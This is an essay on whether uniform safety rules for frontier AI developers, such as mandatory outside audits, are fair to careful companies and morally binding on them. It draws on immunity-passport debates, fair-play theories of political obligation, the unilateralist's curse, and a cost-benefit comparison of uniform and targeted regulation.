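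A developer that asks officials to judge it on its own conduct is still asking them to generalise. An auditor who reads a company's incident logs has to assume that companies with similar logs usually behave well in future. This generalisation is more specific than "frontier developers can be dangerous", and probably better, but someone has to pay to collect the information it requires.

Some generalisations seem wrong even when they are accurate. Times Higher Education's *246 kinds of cheese, but just one way to eat it* (2005), a review of Schauer's book, discusses whether police may stop and search young black men if statistics show that they carry illegal drugs more often than other people. Nobody chooses their race, and such searches further disadvantage people who already face discrimination. Companies choose to build frontier models, and a rule for all companies that do so is not comparably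 insulting.

Schauer, by contrast, may value uniformity too much. Sugden, in *Stop and search the whole gang*, accuses him of treating uniformity for its own sake as a proper aim of national law, even when it means fewer varieties of cheese. Sugden has a point, because if officials could easily and reliably identify the eight careful developers, uniformity alone would be a poor reason to bind them. Any remaining reason would have to come from what uniformity achieves, such as making it harder for officials to single out a company they dislike.

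### Exempting those who can show they are safe

Governments faced this problem in 2020, when they confined whole populations to slow the spread of COVID-19. The usual justification, according to *Ethics of genomic passports*, was that nobody could know who was carrying the virus, so letting anyone move freely increased the risk to everybody. Antibody tests could have weakened that justification by showing who had recovered and was probably immune. Several governments considered "immunity passports", documents that would exempt these people from some restrictions.

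Voo, Reis and colleagues (2020), in *Immunity certification for COVID-19*, base the case for exemption on the principle of least infringement, which holds that governments should choose the measure that restricts liberty least among those that would achieve a public health goal. If a reliable test showed that someone could neither catch nor spread the disease, restricting that person would be unjustified.

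*Immunity passports, fundamental rights and public health hazards* (De Miguel Beriain and Rueda, 2020) makes the argument in legal terms. The European Convention on Human Rights lets a state detain people to prevent the spread of infectious disease. In *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state may do this only if the disease is dangerous to the public and the authorities have found milder measures insufficient. Normally the authorities have to produce the evidence, but during the pandemic governments presumed that entire populations were hazardous. De Miguel Beriain and Rueda argue that governments must drop this presumption for anyone who can prove immunity.

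A careful developer could similarly argue that the regulator's ignorance justifies binding it only until it proves it is safe. The argument is weaker for a company, because losing some profit is much less serious than losing the freedom to leave home. But it still gives the regulator a reason to specify what evidence would be enough.

#### The reply from equality

One objection to immunity passports was that everyone should live under the same restrictions. *Passport to freedom?* (Brown, Savulescu and colleagues, 2020) answers with the case of Chris and Patrick, who both want to see their favourite band. Chris has to stay at home with his daughter, but it would be unfair to make Patrick miss the concert for that reason. Similarly, passports would distinguish between people by the risk they pose, which is a relevant difference. People with passports could also work, pay taxes and help those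 still at home.

A better objection is that not everyone could get a test. Brown and colleagues want testing to be free so that the rich cannot buy their way out of lockdown. De Miguel Beriain and Rueda reply that unequal access is a reason to improve access. Keeping immune people confined until everyone can be tested would make them worse off without making anyone freer, which philosophers call levelling down.

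This reply doesn't work as well for developers, because they compete. Chris loses nothing if Patrick goes to the concert, but a developer that gets an exemption avoids an expense its rivals still have. A small careful company that could not afford the certification process would be worse off than under a rule that bound everyone. An exemption for careful developers is therefore fair only if all of them have a realistic chance of getting it.

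Brown and colleagues also discuss the worry that passports would cause resentment, weaken the feeling that people were "all in this together" and make others less willing to follow the rules, but they call these harms speculative. Among ten companies with legal departments, resentment probably matters less than whether rivals believe the exemptions are granted honestly.

#### The reply from the cost and accuracy of testing

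An exemption also needs a test that works. Brown and colleagues calculate what would have happened if Britain had issued immunity passports using the first rapid antibody test approved in the United States. The test correctly identified 94% of people who had antibodies and 96% of those who did not. They assume 2.68 million people in a population of 67 million were immune. The test would have found about 2.5 million of them, but it would have wrongly certified 2.6 million of the 64.3 million who were not immune. About half of the passports would have gone to people who could still catch and spread the virus.

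The errors occurred mostly because few people in the population were immune. Most of the ten developers in the example are careful, so an equally accurate test would go wrong far less often, with only about one certificate in a hundred going to a careless company. A real test of carefulness would surely be less accurate, and one mistake could do much more harm than one wrongly issued passport, but the low proportion of careless developers still helps the case for exemptions.

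Voo and colleagues think wrongly certifying someone as immune is clearly worse than wrongly denying a certificate, so a test should lean towards caution. They also want governments to decide how much error is acceptable, because private organisations have interests of their own. For the same reason, developers should not set the pass mark for their own exemption.

Brown and colleagues warn against demanding too much accuracy. Releasing only people who tested positive for antibodies would have spread the virus much more slowly than releasing everyone, which many places were starting to do. An imperfect exemption may likewise be much better than no rule, even if it is riskier than applying the rule to everyone.

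Immunity passports would also have needed an expiry date, since immunity to related coronaviruses faded after two or three years. Evidence about a developer would go out of date much sooner. But the analogy favours developers in another respect, because they could earn an exemption by becoming careful. People could earn a passport only by catching the disease, which might have encouraged some to get infected on purpose.

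### What outsiders can claim

Members of the public are innocent parties too. The Medicare break-in put Australians at risk whether or not they had ever used an OpenAI product. Nobody has yet found an arrangement that entirely spares both the public and careful developers. Outsiders bear most of the damage if officials exempt a company that turns out to be careless, and a careful company bears the burden if officials bind it unnecessarily.

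Several considerations favor outsiders in this comparison. A developer chose its line of work and earns money from it, or hopes to. It can pass some of the cost of compliance on to customers, and it can stop building frontier models if the cost becomes too high, whereas outsiders cannot opt out of the risk. One school of thought holds that the main purpose of accident law is to share the burdens and benefits of risky activities fairly, and it seems fair for those who collect most of the profit to pay for most of the reassurance.

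The careful developer can object that its own work is not very risky, so it is paying to reassure people about other developers. This is true, but only the developer can know it. Outsiders see ten companies doing much the same thing in private. They can reasonably refuse to take a company's word when a mistake might kill them and checking would cost the company a small part of its revenue.

Their claim has limits, however. A company's profits do not justify every burden that might be placed on it. Outsiders can ask careful developers to pay for measures that make outsiders safer, but not for paperwork that protects nobody. Outsiders also benefit from AI, for example when it helps find a new medicine, so a rule that held back eight careful companies for years would harm some of the people it was supposed to protect.

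### Sharing the cost

A fixed cost weighs more on a small company. Suppose an outside audit costs $5 million a year whatever the company's size. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $5 billion in revenue and 10% for one with $50 million. But comparing the cost with revenue can exaggerate the hardship. A company that only just met the FRONTIER Act's spending test, $1 billion over three years, would spend about 1.5% of its annual AI budget on the audit. The burden would be more serious for university laboratories and small firms that a broader rule might cover, and its size depends on what compliance costs.

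Lawmakers can give a small developer money, simpler duties or a way to earn an exemption. Simpler duties are the easiest to administer, but they reduce protection unless small developers are less dangerous. Earning an exemption requires passing a test, which small developers may be least able to afford. A subsidy keeps the same check but has someone else pay for it, so it is probably the best option when a small developer could do as much harm as a large one.

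Who should pay for the subsidy is less clear. Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, argued that when people are forbidden to do something merely because it might harm others, those who are made safer should compensate them for the disadvantage. If a state bars someone with epilepsy from driving, for example, it should help with the cost of getting around. On this view, the public would owe careful developers some compensation. But Nozick was thinking of ordinary activities that are important in most people's lives, and he did not think anyone owed compensation to a person forbidden to play Russian roulette on others. Training frontier models falls somewhere between these two cases, and most people don't need to do it.

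Brown and colleagues make a related proposal for the pandemic, in which some of the wealth created by people with passports would support those still in lockdown. The equivalent for AI would make careless developers pay the careful ones. If ten developers each paid $5 million for an audit, a fine of $20 million on each of the two that failed would refund the other eight in full. However, a careful company that failed because of an auditor's mistake would lose $25 million, including the audit fee. And if both careless companies improved enough to pass, which is the purpose of the rule, there would be no fines to fund the refunds, so public money would be a steadier source.

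### When a mandatory audit is fair

A careful developer has good reason to accept a uniform rule if officials have no cheaper reliable way to find careless companies, if the rule changes what those companies do, and if the burden is proportionate to the danger. It can also expect the burden to shrink as evidence builds up that it is careful. Outsiders have good reason to accept the same rule if no company can exempt itself just by saying it is careful. They would also want officials to check too many companies rather than too few, and companies that fail a check to face consequences.

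A mandatory outside audit can meet these conditions better than most rules because the burden it imposes is itself the test. In the pandemic, the burden was a lockdown, and a blood test was the way out of it. The argument for immunity passports supported releasing people who had tested positive for antibodies, not people who skipped the test because they felt sure of the result. Similarly, a developer that wants to skip its first audit because it is careful is asking officials to assume what the audit is meant to find out.

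After several clean audits, the developer has a stronger case, and officials could reasonably audit it less often or in less depth, as long as they kept some unannounced checks and returned to full audits after a major change to its models or security. Voo and colleagues caution against treating people as infectious merely because they lack proof of immunity. Likewise, officials should not treat the fact that a developer has not yet earned lighter audits as evidence of carelessness, because the developer may simply be new.

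The audit would become unfair to careful developers if auditors examined only documents, because a careless company could then pass by writing good ones. It would also be unfair if the auditor leaked trade secrets, and no subsidy would make up for that loss. Outsiders would object most to gaps in coverage, such as a revenue test that exempted a well-funded laboratory. Careful developers would also have reason to object, since they would be paying for audits while a rival with equally powerful models paid nothing.

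The same reasoning gives much less support to a rule that makes every developer delay its releases by six months. A test could be a less restrictive alternative to the delay, as the antibody test might have been to lockdown. If a model had passed a sufficiently reliable outside test, its developer could fairly ask why it still had to wait. Officials might answer that hospitals and banks needed time to fix weaknesses the model could exploit, but they could no longer justify the delay by saying that they could not tell whether the developer was careful.

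## Whether careful developers owe compliance

Suppose the law requires an outside test before any developer releases a new model, and one of the eight careful developers wants to skip it. The company has tested the model thoroughly itself, the model is harmless, and nobody would ever find out that the company skipped the outside test. The company is legally obliged to have the test done. It is harder to say whether it is also morally obliged to, because skipping the test would endanger no one.

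Whether careful developers owe compliance is part of what philosophers call the problem of political obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* defines a political obligation as a moral duty to obey the law. Someone with this duty has a reason to do what the law requires because the law requires it, whatever the merits of the act, although other reasons can outweigh it. Many philosophers doubt that anyone has such a duty. The political philosopher George Klosko writes that no theory of political obligation is generally accepted, and that the dominant view may now be that no such obligations exist in the traditional sense.

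The developer's question concerns only one rule, which guards against a serious danger. A company could have a duty to obey that rule even if nobody had a duty to obey the law in general.

### Fair play

One argument for such a duty is the principle of fair play. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* names the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, writing in 1955, as among the first to articulate it. In Hart's version, people who limit their freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to "similar submission" from those who have benefited. A fare dodger on a half-empty train harms nobody, but he is unfair to the passengers who paid. Fair play can therefore apply to a careful developer's harmless breach, which is hard to condemn under most other moral principles.

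John Rawls argues in *Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play* (1964) that anyone who has accepted the benefits of a cooperative scheme has to do their part in it, provided the scheme meets certain conditions. It must be just and benefit its members. It must also depend on nearly everyone cooperating, cooperation must require some sacrifice, and it must be possible to enjoy the benefits without contributing.

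A rule that requires outside tests meets most of these conditions if it is reasonably just. The tests cost money, and one company could skip a test of a harmless model without making anyone less safe. Near-universal cooperation matters because a single careless developer could cause a disaster. A careful developer also benefits when its rivals comply. Its staff are safer, and it is less likely to lose customers to a company that skips the tests or to suffer for a rival's mistakes, as Australia's other AI companies may after OpenAI's Medicare breach.

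The scheme produces evidence of care as well as care itself. Governments, customers and rivals can use this evidence, which developers produce by letting somebody else judge their models. A careful developer that skips the test can object that it already repays the benefit it gets from its rivals' care by being careful itself. That would be enough if the scheme produced only care, but the developer also relies on its rivals to accept outside judgment of their safety while refusing to accept it itself.

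#### Benefits nobody asked for

Robert Nozick thought the whole principle was mistaken. In his best-known example, your neighbours set up a public address system and assign each of the 365 people in the neighbourhood one day to run it. They play records, read the news and tell stories, and you have enjoyed listening for 138 days when your turn comes. Nozick argued that you don't have to give up your day, because people can't put you under an obligation by giving you something you didn't ask for. A developer that opposed the testing law could say the same about the benefits of its rivals' tests.

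A. John Simmons, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), replied that the principle of fair play can be defended if it covers only people who accept a benefit, not those who merely receive it. Drawing water from a well that the neighbours dug counts as accepting a benefit, but hearing a loudspeaker through an open window does not. *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice* reports general agreement that the principle applies to excludable goods, which a scheme can withhold from people who don't contribute. But the most important things a state provides, such as national defence and public health, reach everyone, so nobody can accept them in the usual sense. This is one reason for the sceptical position, described in *Obligation, political* (Simmons 2019), that all or most citizens have no political obligations, even in decent states.

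Under the principle of fair play, the case for a duty to comply is stronger for developers than for citizens, because companies choose to build frontier models, while most people are born into a state. Some of the benefits of a safety scheme are also excludable. A developer that uses a safety certificate to win government contracts has plainly accepted a benefit. A company that asked for regulation, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026, also cannot easily say that the benefits were forced on it, unless the legislature passed a very different rule from the one it wanted. A developer that opposed the law and uses no certificate has received benefits without accepting them, and owes nothing under Simmons's version of the principle.

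Klosko replies that some public goods are important enough to create obligations even for people who never accepted them. According to *Two fair-play theories of political obligation*, he requires that the good be worth the effort of providing it, be fairly distributed, and be "presumptively beneficial", meaning that it is rational for everyone to want it. National defence passes this test, but neighbourhood entertainment does not.

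Protection from an AI disaster passes too, if the danger is nearly as great as supporters of regulation believe. Relief from competition does not, since a company that expects to win by moving fast has no reason to want it. Fairness depends on how legislators write the rule, and a law that charged a small laboratory a tenth of its revenue while exempting a richer one with no sales would probably be unfair. Klosko's version therefore obliges even an unwilling developer to take part in tests that substantially reduce the chance of disaster, but it doesn't support requiring paperwork that has no such effect.

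Fair play also works better for a single safety rule than for a whole legal system. *Political Obligation as Fair Play* defends the theory against six objections. Apart from Nozick, the critics who raise them accept the principle within its proper sphere and deny only that it covers political obligation. Ten companies under one testing rule look much more like a joint enterprise than millions of strangers under a tax code do.

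### The driver who can speed safely

Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, discuss drivers in much the same position as the careful developer. Some highly competent drivers know they can drive safely well above the speed limit, or after drinking more than the law allows. Criminal lawyers often call such offences "abstract endangerment", and Duff earlier wrote of "implicit endangerment", but Duff and Marshall now consider these labels misleading. Someone who takes a blind corner on the wrong side of the road drives dangerously even if nothing is coming, because she takes the risk that something is. A driver who knows she is safe does not take this kind of risk.

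Duff and Marshall still think the skilled driver should obey the speed limit. If the rule were "keep to the limit unless you know that you can safely exceed it", overconfident drivers would apply the exception to themselves, and the police would find breaches harder to prove. The public would also lose the benefits of a system in which everyone can be seen to follow the same rules. The state therefore has to tell the skilled driver, unusually, that she must obey to make sure that other people drive safely. Duff and Marshall argue that if the rule is well designed and the burden on her is reasonable, she has a civic duty to accept it. They add that regulations can bind visitors as guests, which would presumably cover an American developer operating in Australia.

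It matters that drivers are seen to obey speed limits, because other people cannot check their skill. A judgment published by the National Archives describes a trained driver who averaged 148–149 miles per hour over nearly five kilometres of an English motorway, and reached 61 and 91 miles per hour on two stretches with a 30 limit. He said his instructions were to practise his skills on his own initiative. However good he was, a pedestrian could not have told him from a reckless driver. People who share a road owe one another safety and some assurance of it, and keeping to a public limit is an easy way to give that assurance. An outside test does the same for a developer, because a careless rival could match the developer's own statement that its model is harmless.

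The argument also affects how officials should treat a careful developer that breaks the rule. In Duff and Marshall's account, the skilled driver's offence is breaking a regulation that she had a duty to obey, and a court should not sentence her as unfit to drive unless somebody has proved that she was. A court should likewise punish the careful developer for evading a check that applies to all developers, which is much less serious than exposing the public to a catastrophe.

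The comparison with driving is imperfect in two ways. First, a speed limit delays a driver by a few minutes, but a delayed release could make a company lose its lead, so it is harder to show that the burden is reasonable. Duff and Marshall do not claim that people must obey misguided or corruptly made regulations, and a developer could argue that a pointless six-month delay falls outside the duty. The second difference weakens the developer's case. A driver may have years of experience and a test result showing that alcohol barely affects her, while a developer is judging a model that has never existed before, so developers who really know that a breach is safe must be much rarer than drivers who do.

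### Alexander's gap

Alexander (1991), in *The Gap*, is less confident that the skilled driver should obey. He thinks she may be right to speed and the state may be right to fine her for it. He argues that there is always a possible gap between what we have reason to do and what we have reason to make our rules demand. Sherwin, in *The Importance of 'The Gap'*, treats this as a central dilemma about following rules and the authority of law.

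An invented example shows how the gap arises. The law forbids releasing a modified model until an outside body has tested it, which takes two weeks. Attackers are exploiting a flaw in a model already on the market, and its developer has a fix ready. Releasing the fix today would prevent $1 million of harm.

Legislators could write an exception for urgent fixes. Suppose the eight careful companies would each use it correctly once a year, preventing $1 million of harm each time, or $8 million in all. The two careless companies would each use it to rush out three badly tested changes a year, each causing an expected $2 million of harm, or $12 million in all. The exception would do more harm than good, so the legislators are right to leave it out. Yet a careful company with an urgent fix would still do $1 million of good by breaking the rule.

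Alexander gives two reasons why good rules have this feature. First, lawmakers make mistakes, but somebody's decision has to be final. Second, the people who follow rules also make mistakes, and they often do better following a blunt rule than applying its purpose case by case. He thinks lawmakers can judge some consequences better because they have more expertise or decide in better conditions. Investors waiting for a launch, for example, make it harder for a company to judge well whether to delay it.

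Legislators cannot close the gap by letting people break the rule whenever the reasons for breaking it are stronger, because that would leave every decision to the people the rule is supposed to guide. Schauer favoured a compromise in which people may break a rule only when the case for breaking it is stronger by some margin. If the margin in the example were $5 million, the developer could release a fix that prevented $20 million of harm, but the fix that prevents $1 million would still be illegal even though it is worth releasing.

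Excusing everyone whose breach turns out to be justified has a drawback too, because it encourages breaches by people who wrongly believe they are justified. Alexander therefore accepts that it may be right to punish people who did the right thing, though he admits that officials find this hard to do. He also rejects the idea that laws create moral reasons of their own, which puts him at odds with the argument from civic duty. But he points out that even if they did, this would narrow the gap but not close it, unless the duty to obey outweighed everything else.

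Other writers think he makes too much of the problem. Almeida Ribeiro (2018), in *Between Legality and Anarchy*, calls it real but manageable, and *Comments on Larry Alexander* suggests that it may be less stark in practice than in theory. For frontier AI they are probably right. With only ten companies to supervise, an official could approve an urgent fix by telephone within hours and check it afterwards. Careful companies could then release most of their fixes, while careless ones would have to persuade the official first. If the law offers such a route, a company that breaks the rule without trying it has a poor excuse.

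### Why confidence is weak evidence

The gap helps only a developer that is right about its own case, and a developer that is wrong may feel just as sure. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who want only what is best for everyone and who could each take a step that would affect all the others. They show that if each agent acts on its own judgment, somebody will take the step more often than is optimal, which they call the unilateralist's curse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, starts from a similar problem at auctions, where the bidder who values the item most wins and so may well have paid too much.

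Suppose five developers have each built a model with the same capabilities, and publishing any model's weights would be dangerous. Each developer has an independent 10% chance of misjudging publication as safe, and one such mistake is enough to expose the public to the danger. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 41%. With ten developers, it would be 65%.

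A developer that is about to publish should therefore ask why nobody else has. Suppose it initially thought the release equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that developers also recognise a safe release nine times out of ten. Its own favourable verdict raises the probability of safety to 90%. If it then learns that the other four all judged publication dangerous, the probability falls to about 0.1%. Even if one of the four agrees with it, the probability is only 10%. Sincere confidence is very weak evidence of safety here, because a developer that wants to go ahead alone has usually made a mistake.

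Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage acting alone. If the five developers published only when at least three thought it safe, the chance of a dangerous publication would fall from 41% to under 1%. But if every developer had a veto and a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe and useful release, at least one would block it 41% of the time.

These figures depend on the developers' mistakes being independent. If all five relied on the same faulty test, they would make the same mistake, and consulting one another would help little. Developers also usually release different models that their rivals know almost nothing about, so the second opinion has to come from an outside tester. That is a good reason to carry out the test the law requires, but a much weaker reason to comply with a rule about, for example, the format of a report, where a misjudgment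 would hurt nobody.

Deference can also go too far. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* quotes an admission in the original paper that historical experience does not clearly support the principle. People who went ahead against the general opinion have often been right. But a developer that wants to skip a test is not usually like a lone dissenter whom others are trying to silence. If the developer is right, the test will probably confirm it after a delay of a few weeks.

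### When rivals ignore the rule

The argument so far assumes that most of the careful developer's rivals obey the rule. If the two careless companies ignore it and nobody stops them, the careful developer still has a duty to comply, because in Hart's version the duty is owed to those who submit to the rule, and the other seven careful companies still do. If all nine rivals ignored the rule, the duty of fair play would lapse, because there would be no restraint to reciprocate and Rawls's condition of near-universal cooperation would fail.

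The developer would still have a duty not to endanger people, which does not depend on what its rivals do. It might reasonably stop paying for a certificate that had become meaningless, but it would still have to secure its models against theft.

The harder case is a developer that says compliance would make the world less safe because a careless rival would win. Much the same worry led Anthropic to qualify its pledge to pause. The race model described earlier can test this claim. In its example, the leader was ahead by 0.2 and took only a fifth of the possible precautions.

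| What the rival does | Chance of disaster if the leader takes every precaution | Chance of disaster if the leader takes just under a fifth of them |
|---|---|---|
| Takes as many precautions as it can while still winning | About 20% | About 80% |
| Takes none, whatever the leader does | 100% | Just over 80% |

Against the first kind of rival, a leader that cared only about avoiding disaster would take every precaution and lose the race, and the rival could win while still taking nearly four-fifths of them. Skipping precautions to stay ahead makes sense only against the second kind, and even then it leaves a very high risk. A developer that breaks a safety rule for this reason therefore needs evidence that its rival would be reckless even when it could be careful. Companies have an obvious motive to believe this about their competitors.

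A developer with such evidence can also report its rival to the regulator, or announce that it will stop complying by a certain date unless officials enforce the rule. Either step lets other people judge whether the developer's reasons are good, which they could not do if it quietly copied its rival's non-compliance.

### Before there is a rule

Fair play requires very little of a developer when no scheme exists. If one company holds back a model out of caution, its rivals benefit but owe it nothing. Fair play requires more once several companies restrain themselves, each expecting the others to do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised to host outside evaluators. If both do so and one then drops out while continuing to benefit, it would treat the other unfairly and also break its promise.

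Rawls thought people have a natural duty to support just institutions, whether or not they have accepted any benefits. As he later described it in *A Theory of Justice*, the duty includes helping to establish just arrangements that do not yet exist, at least when doing so is not much of a burden. A careful developer could do this by telling legislators what it knows about the risks and not lobbying against a reasonable bill. It would not have to give up its place in the industry while waiting for the law.

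People have a duty not to endanger others even without a law, but law often settles what that duty requires. Drivers should always keep to their own side of the road at a blind corner, for example, but a rule determines which side that is. Similarly, leaving a dangerous model where thieves can copy it is already wrong, but releasing a model without giving the government 30 days' notice becomes wrong only when a legislature sets that period.

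Outside testing falls in between. It reduces a real danger, but without a rule, each developer has to decide for itself how much testing is enough and who should do it. The unilateralist's curse is then at its worst, because no regulator can stop the most optimistic company from releasing its model. If a model could do serious harm, its developer should find a competent outsider who is free to say no, and should wait for the answer before releasing it.

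## When one rule for all beats targeting: a calculation

Both the fairness of a uniform rule and the duty to obey it depend partly on whether the rule does more good than the alternatives. That depends largely on six quantities, which a simple calculation can combine.

Suppose a law requires stronger security against model theft, which costs each developer it binds $5 million a year. The law prevents an average of $100 million of harm a year at each of the two careless developers and none at the eight careful ones. The regulator can bind all ten, or test all ten and bind only those the test flags. The test costs $1 million per developer and flags a careless developer 70% of the time and a careful one 20% of the time. Economists have modelled this kind of targeted rule for other industries. In *Activity-Generating Regulation*, for example, a regulator classes a power plant's design as safe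 or less safe and requires extra measures only for the less safe ones.

Binding everyone prevents $200 million of harm and costs $50 million, for a net gain of $150 million. Testing first flags, on average, 1.4 of the two careless developers and 1.6 of the eight careful ones. It therefore prevents $140 million of harm but costs $15 million in compliance and $10 million in testing, for a net gain of $115 million.

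### The inequality

Let q be the share of developers that are risky, B the expected harm the rule prevents at each of them, and c the cost of compliance. Let s be the chance that the test catches a risky developer, f the chance that it flags a careful one, and k the cost of testing each developer. Per developer, the uniform rule is worth

qB − c,

and the targeted rule is worth

qs(B − c) − (1 − q)fc − k.

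To compare them, it helps to write the uniform rule's value as q(B − c) − (1 − q)c, which is the same amount divided between risky and careful developers. Both rules bind the developers that the test flags, so those cancel out. What remains is the developers that the test clears. Among these, the uniform rule gains B − c from each risky one and wastes c on each careful one. It also saves the cost of testing. The uniform rule is therefore better when

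q(1 − s)(B − c) + k > (1 − q)(1 − f)c.

In the table, B varies and the other numbers are the same as in the example (q = 0.2, c = 5, s = 0.7, f = 0.2 and k = 1). All amounts are in millions of dollars per developer, and having no rule is worth 0.

| Harm prevented at each risky developer (B) | Uniform rule | Targeted rule | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 11.5 | Uniform |
| 30 | 1 | 1.7 | Targeted |
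| 20 | −1 | 0.3 | Targeted |
| 10 | −3 | −1.1 | No rule |

The targeted rule becomes worthwhile when B reaches about 17.9, and the uniform rule overtakes it at about 41.7. Between those values, targeting is the best option, though the uniform rule is also better than no rule once B passes 25.

Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat every patient with certain symptoms, test first, or treat nobody. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, trace the reasoning back to an 1884 paper by Peirce on the value of tornado forecasts. They calculate how common a disease must be for each option to be best, and their formulas also apply to q. If B is 100, the regulator should have no rule when fewer than 3% of developers are risky, target when the share is between 3% and about 9%, and bind everyone above that. A regulator that knew only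 that between one and four of the ten were risky could therefore safely choose the uniform rule. If B is 30, the boundaries are about 11% and 26%, so the regulator should have no rule with one risky developer, a targeted rule with two, and a uniform rule with three or four.

### When the test is poor or expensive

If the test is useless, it flags risky and careful developers equally often, so s = f. The value of the targeted rule is then

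s(qB − c) − k,

which is a fraction of the uniform rule's value, less the cost of a test that achieved nothing. Whenever the uniform rule is better than no rule, it is therefore better than targeting too. With B at 100 and a test no better than a coin toss, targeting is worth 6.5 per developer and the uniform rule 15.

But if qB is less than c, a regulator that cannot tell developers apart should leave them all alone. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) make the equivalent point for doctors in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*. If a patient has a 20% chance of needing treatment, treating is worthwhile only if failing to treat a patient who needs it is at least four times as bad as treating one who doesn't. In the AI example, leaving a risky developer unbound loses B − c and binding a careful one loses c, so the same ratio requires B to be at least 25.

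The same reasoning explains why even a fairly good test may not justify exempting the developers that pass it. In the example, about 9% of the developers the test clears are risky. That is much less than 20%, but if each risky developer could do $100 million of preventable harm, it is still worth spending $5 million on each developer that passed to bind them all. An exemption makes sense only if the preventable harm expected from the developers that pass is smaller than the cost of binding them.

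American regulators and airline pilots argued about this for years. In 1959 the Federal Aviation Administration barred anyone over sixty from flying commercial airliners, while admitting that it could not say at what age a pilot became dangerous. The pilots' association complained that the rule grounded healthy pilots, but it lost in court (Diver, 1983, *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*). The agency refused every request for an exemption. Congress then ordered a study, whose panel examined a wide range of medical tests and flight simulations. None predicted a pilot's decline accurately enough to replace the age limit.

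By the early 1980s, between 500 and 1,000 pilots turned sixty each year, and the pilots' association put the cost of training a replacement at $250,000. Diver noted that the rule grounded more skilled pilots than before, but that a more selective rule would also have entrusted more passengers to pilots whose failing health no test could detect. He found the balance so uncertain that even a modest saving on hearings justified keeping the rule. It was a blanket rule only among pilots over sixty, though, since the agency had already used age to exempt everyone younger.

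Testing can also be too expensive, however accurate it is. The regulator must pay to test every developer, including those where the result changes nothing. Kaplow makes a similar point about courts, which must pay to examine the details of each case because they do not know in advance which details will matter. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study of rural Burkina Faso, calculates a "maximal test cost", above which testing is never the best option. For the test in the example, with B at 100, the maximum would be about $2.4 million per developer, whatever share of developers is risky.

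If testing costs as much as compliance, a targeted rule cannot beat a uniform one as long as B exceeds c. The two costs are likely to be equal when the rule requires an outside audit, because the same audit serves as both the test and the compliance burden.

A regulator can improve its test, usually by spending more. If $2 million per developer bought a test that caught 90% of risky developers and flagged only 10% of careful ones, the uniform rule would win only when B was above 85, about twice the earlier figure. The regulator could instead give a second test of the same quality to developers that pass the first, and bind those that fail either. The uniform rule would then win when B was above about 53, provided the two tests' errors were independent.

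However, regulators may not want to pay for good tests. *Both eyes open (2023)* models regulators that choose how much to invest in evaluating advanced AI. Those that invest more are much more likely to detect unsafe behaviour, but if nobody can tell which regulators these are, investing less is more profitable. A legislature that chose a targeted rule expecting a test to catch 90% of risky developers might end up with a test that catches far fewer.

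### The factual questions behind the dispute

People who disagree about uniform and targeted rules often disagree about one of the six quantities without saying so. The last column compares the two kinds of rule with each other, not with the absence of a rule.

| Term | Question of fact | A higher value favours |
|---|---|---|
| q | What share of developers would be careless without the rule? | Uniform rule |
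| B | How much expected harm would the rule prevent at each careless developer? | Uniform rule |
| c | What does compliance cost each developer, including delay and the expense of checking it? | Targeted rule |
| s | How often does the test catch a careless developer? | Targeted rule |
| f | How often does the test flag a careful developer? | Uniform rule |
| k | How much does it cost to test each developer? | Uniform rule |

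The race argument is mainly a claim about q, because it implies that companies that look careful would cut corners if their rivals were free to do so. Governor Newsom's doubts that size and cost indicate danger were partly about s and f. If officials had no better sign, those doubts would count against targeting, because a threshold unrelated to care works like the useless test.

The shortage of skilled officials raises both k and c, because sorting ten developers (k) and checking that all ten comply (c) each take expert staff. How hard compliance is to check depends on the rule. *Safety cases for frontier AI (2024)* compares specific rules with safety cases, in which a developer must argue, with evidence, that its system is safe. Compliance with a specific rule is easier to check, whereas an inadequate safety case may pass review. But a specific rule may require the wrong precautions and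 so prevent less harm.

Researchers can narrow some of these disagreements by measuring how accurately inspectors and AI evaluations identify dangerous firms, and how much compliance costs. B is harder to measure because there is no data on how often a rule would prevent a catastrophe that has never happened.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that careful developers pay the full cost of compliance, although many already do much of what a rule would require. Suppose the security law would cost each careful developer only $1 million more than it spends now, while each careless one still had to pay $5 million. The uniform rule would then be better than no rule once B passed 9, and better than the targeted rule at every B above 9. A careful company saves little from an exemption if it would take nearly the same precautions anyway. The extra cost stays low only if the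 law accepts the precautions the company already takes. If the law required a different method that was no safer, careful companies might have to pay for both.

The calculation also holds the strictness of the rule fixed, but a legislature could choose a less strict rule instead of exempting anyone. Shavell finds that the best uniform standard is usually lower when companies are also liable for the harm they do, because liability leads the more dangerous ones to do more than the standard requires. A lower standard reduces c for every company without requiring a test.

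The share of risky developers may change with the rule. If two more developers would become careless unless the law bound all their rivals, q would be 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the uniform rule would overtake targeting at a B of about 17 instead of 42. A good test makes targeting more attractive by giving careless companies a reason to improve before they take it, though they might learn to pass without improving. B can change too, since developers adjust how they build a product once they know who must meet a standard. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that such responses can make a weak rule backfire.

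#### Putting a price on catastrophe

Nobody can estimate the cost or likelihood of a catastrophe with much confidence. Regulators in other fields have the same difficulty with smaller harms. In 2014 the US Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new vehicles, although it estimated that this would cost $546 million to $620 million and bring measurable benefits of only $265 million to $396 million. It did so partly because many of the victims were very young children, some run over by their own parents, and it thought the usual monetary value of a life left out some of that loss.

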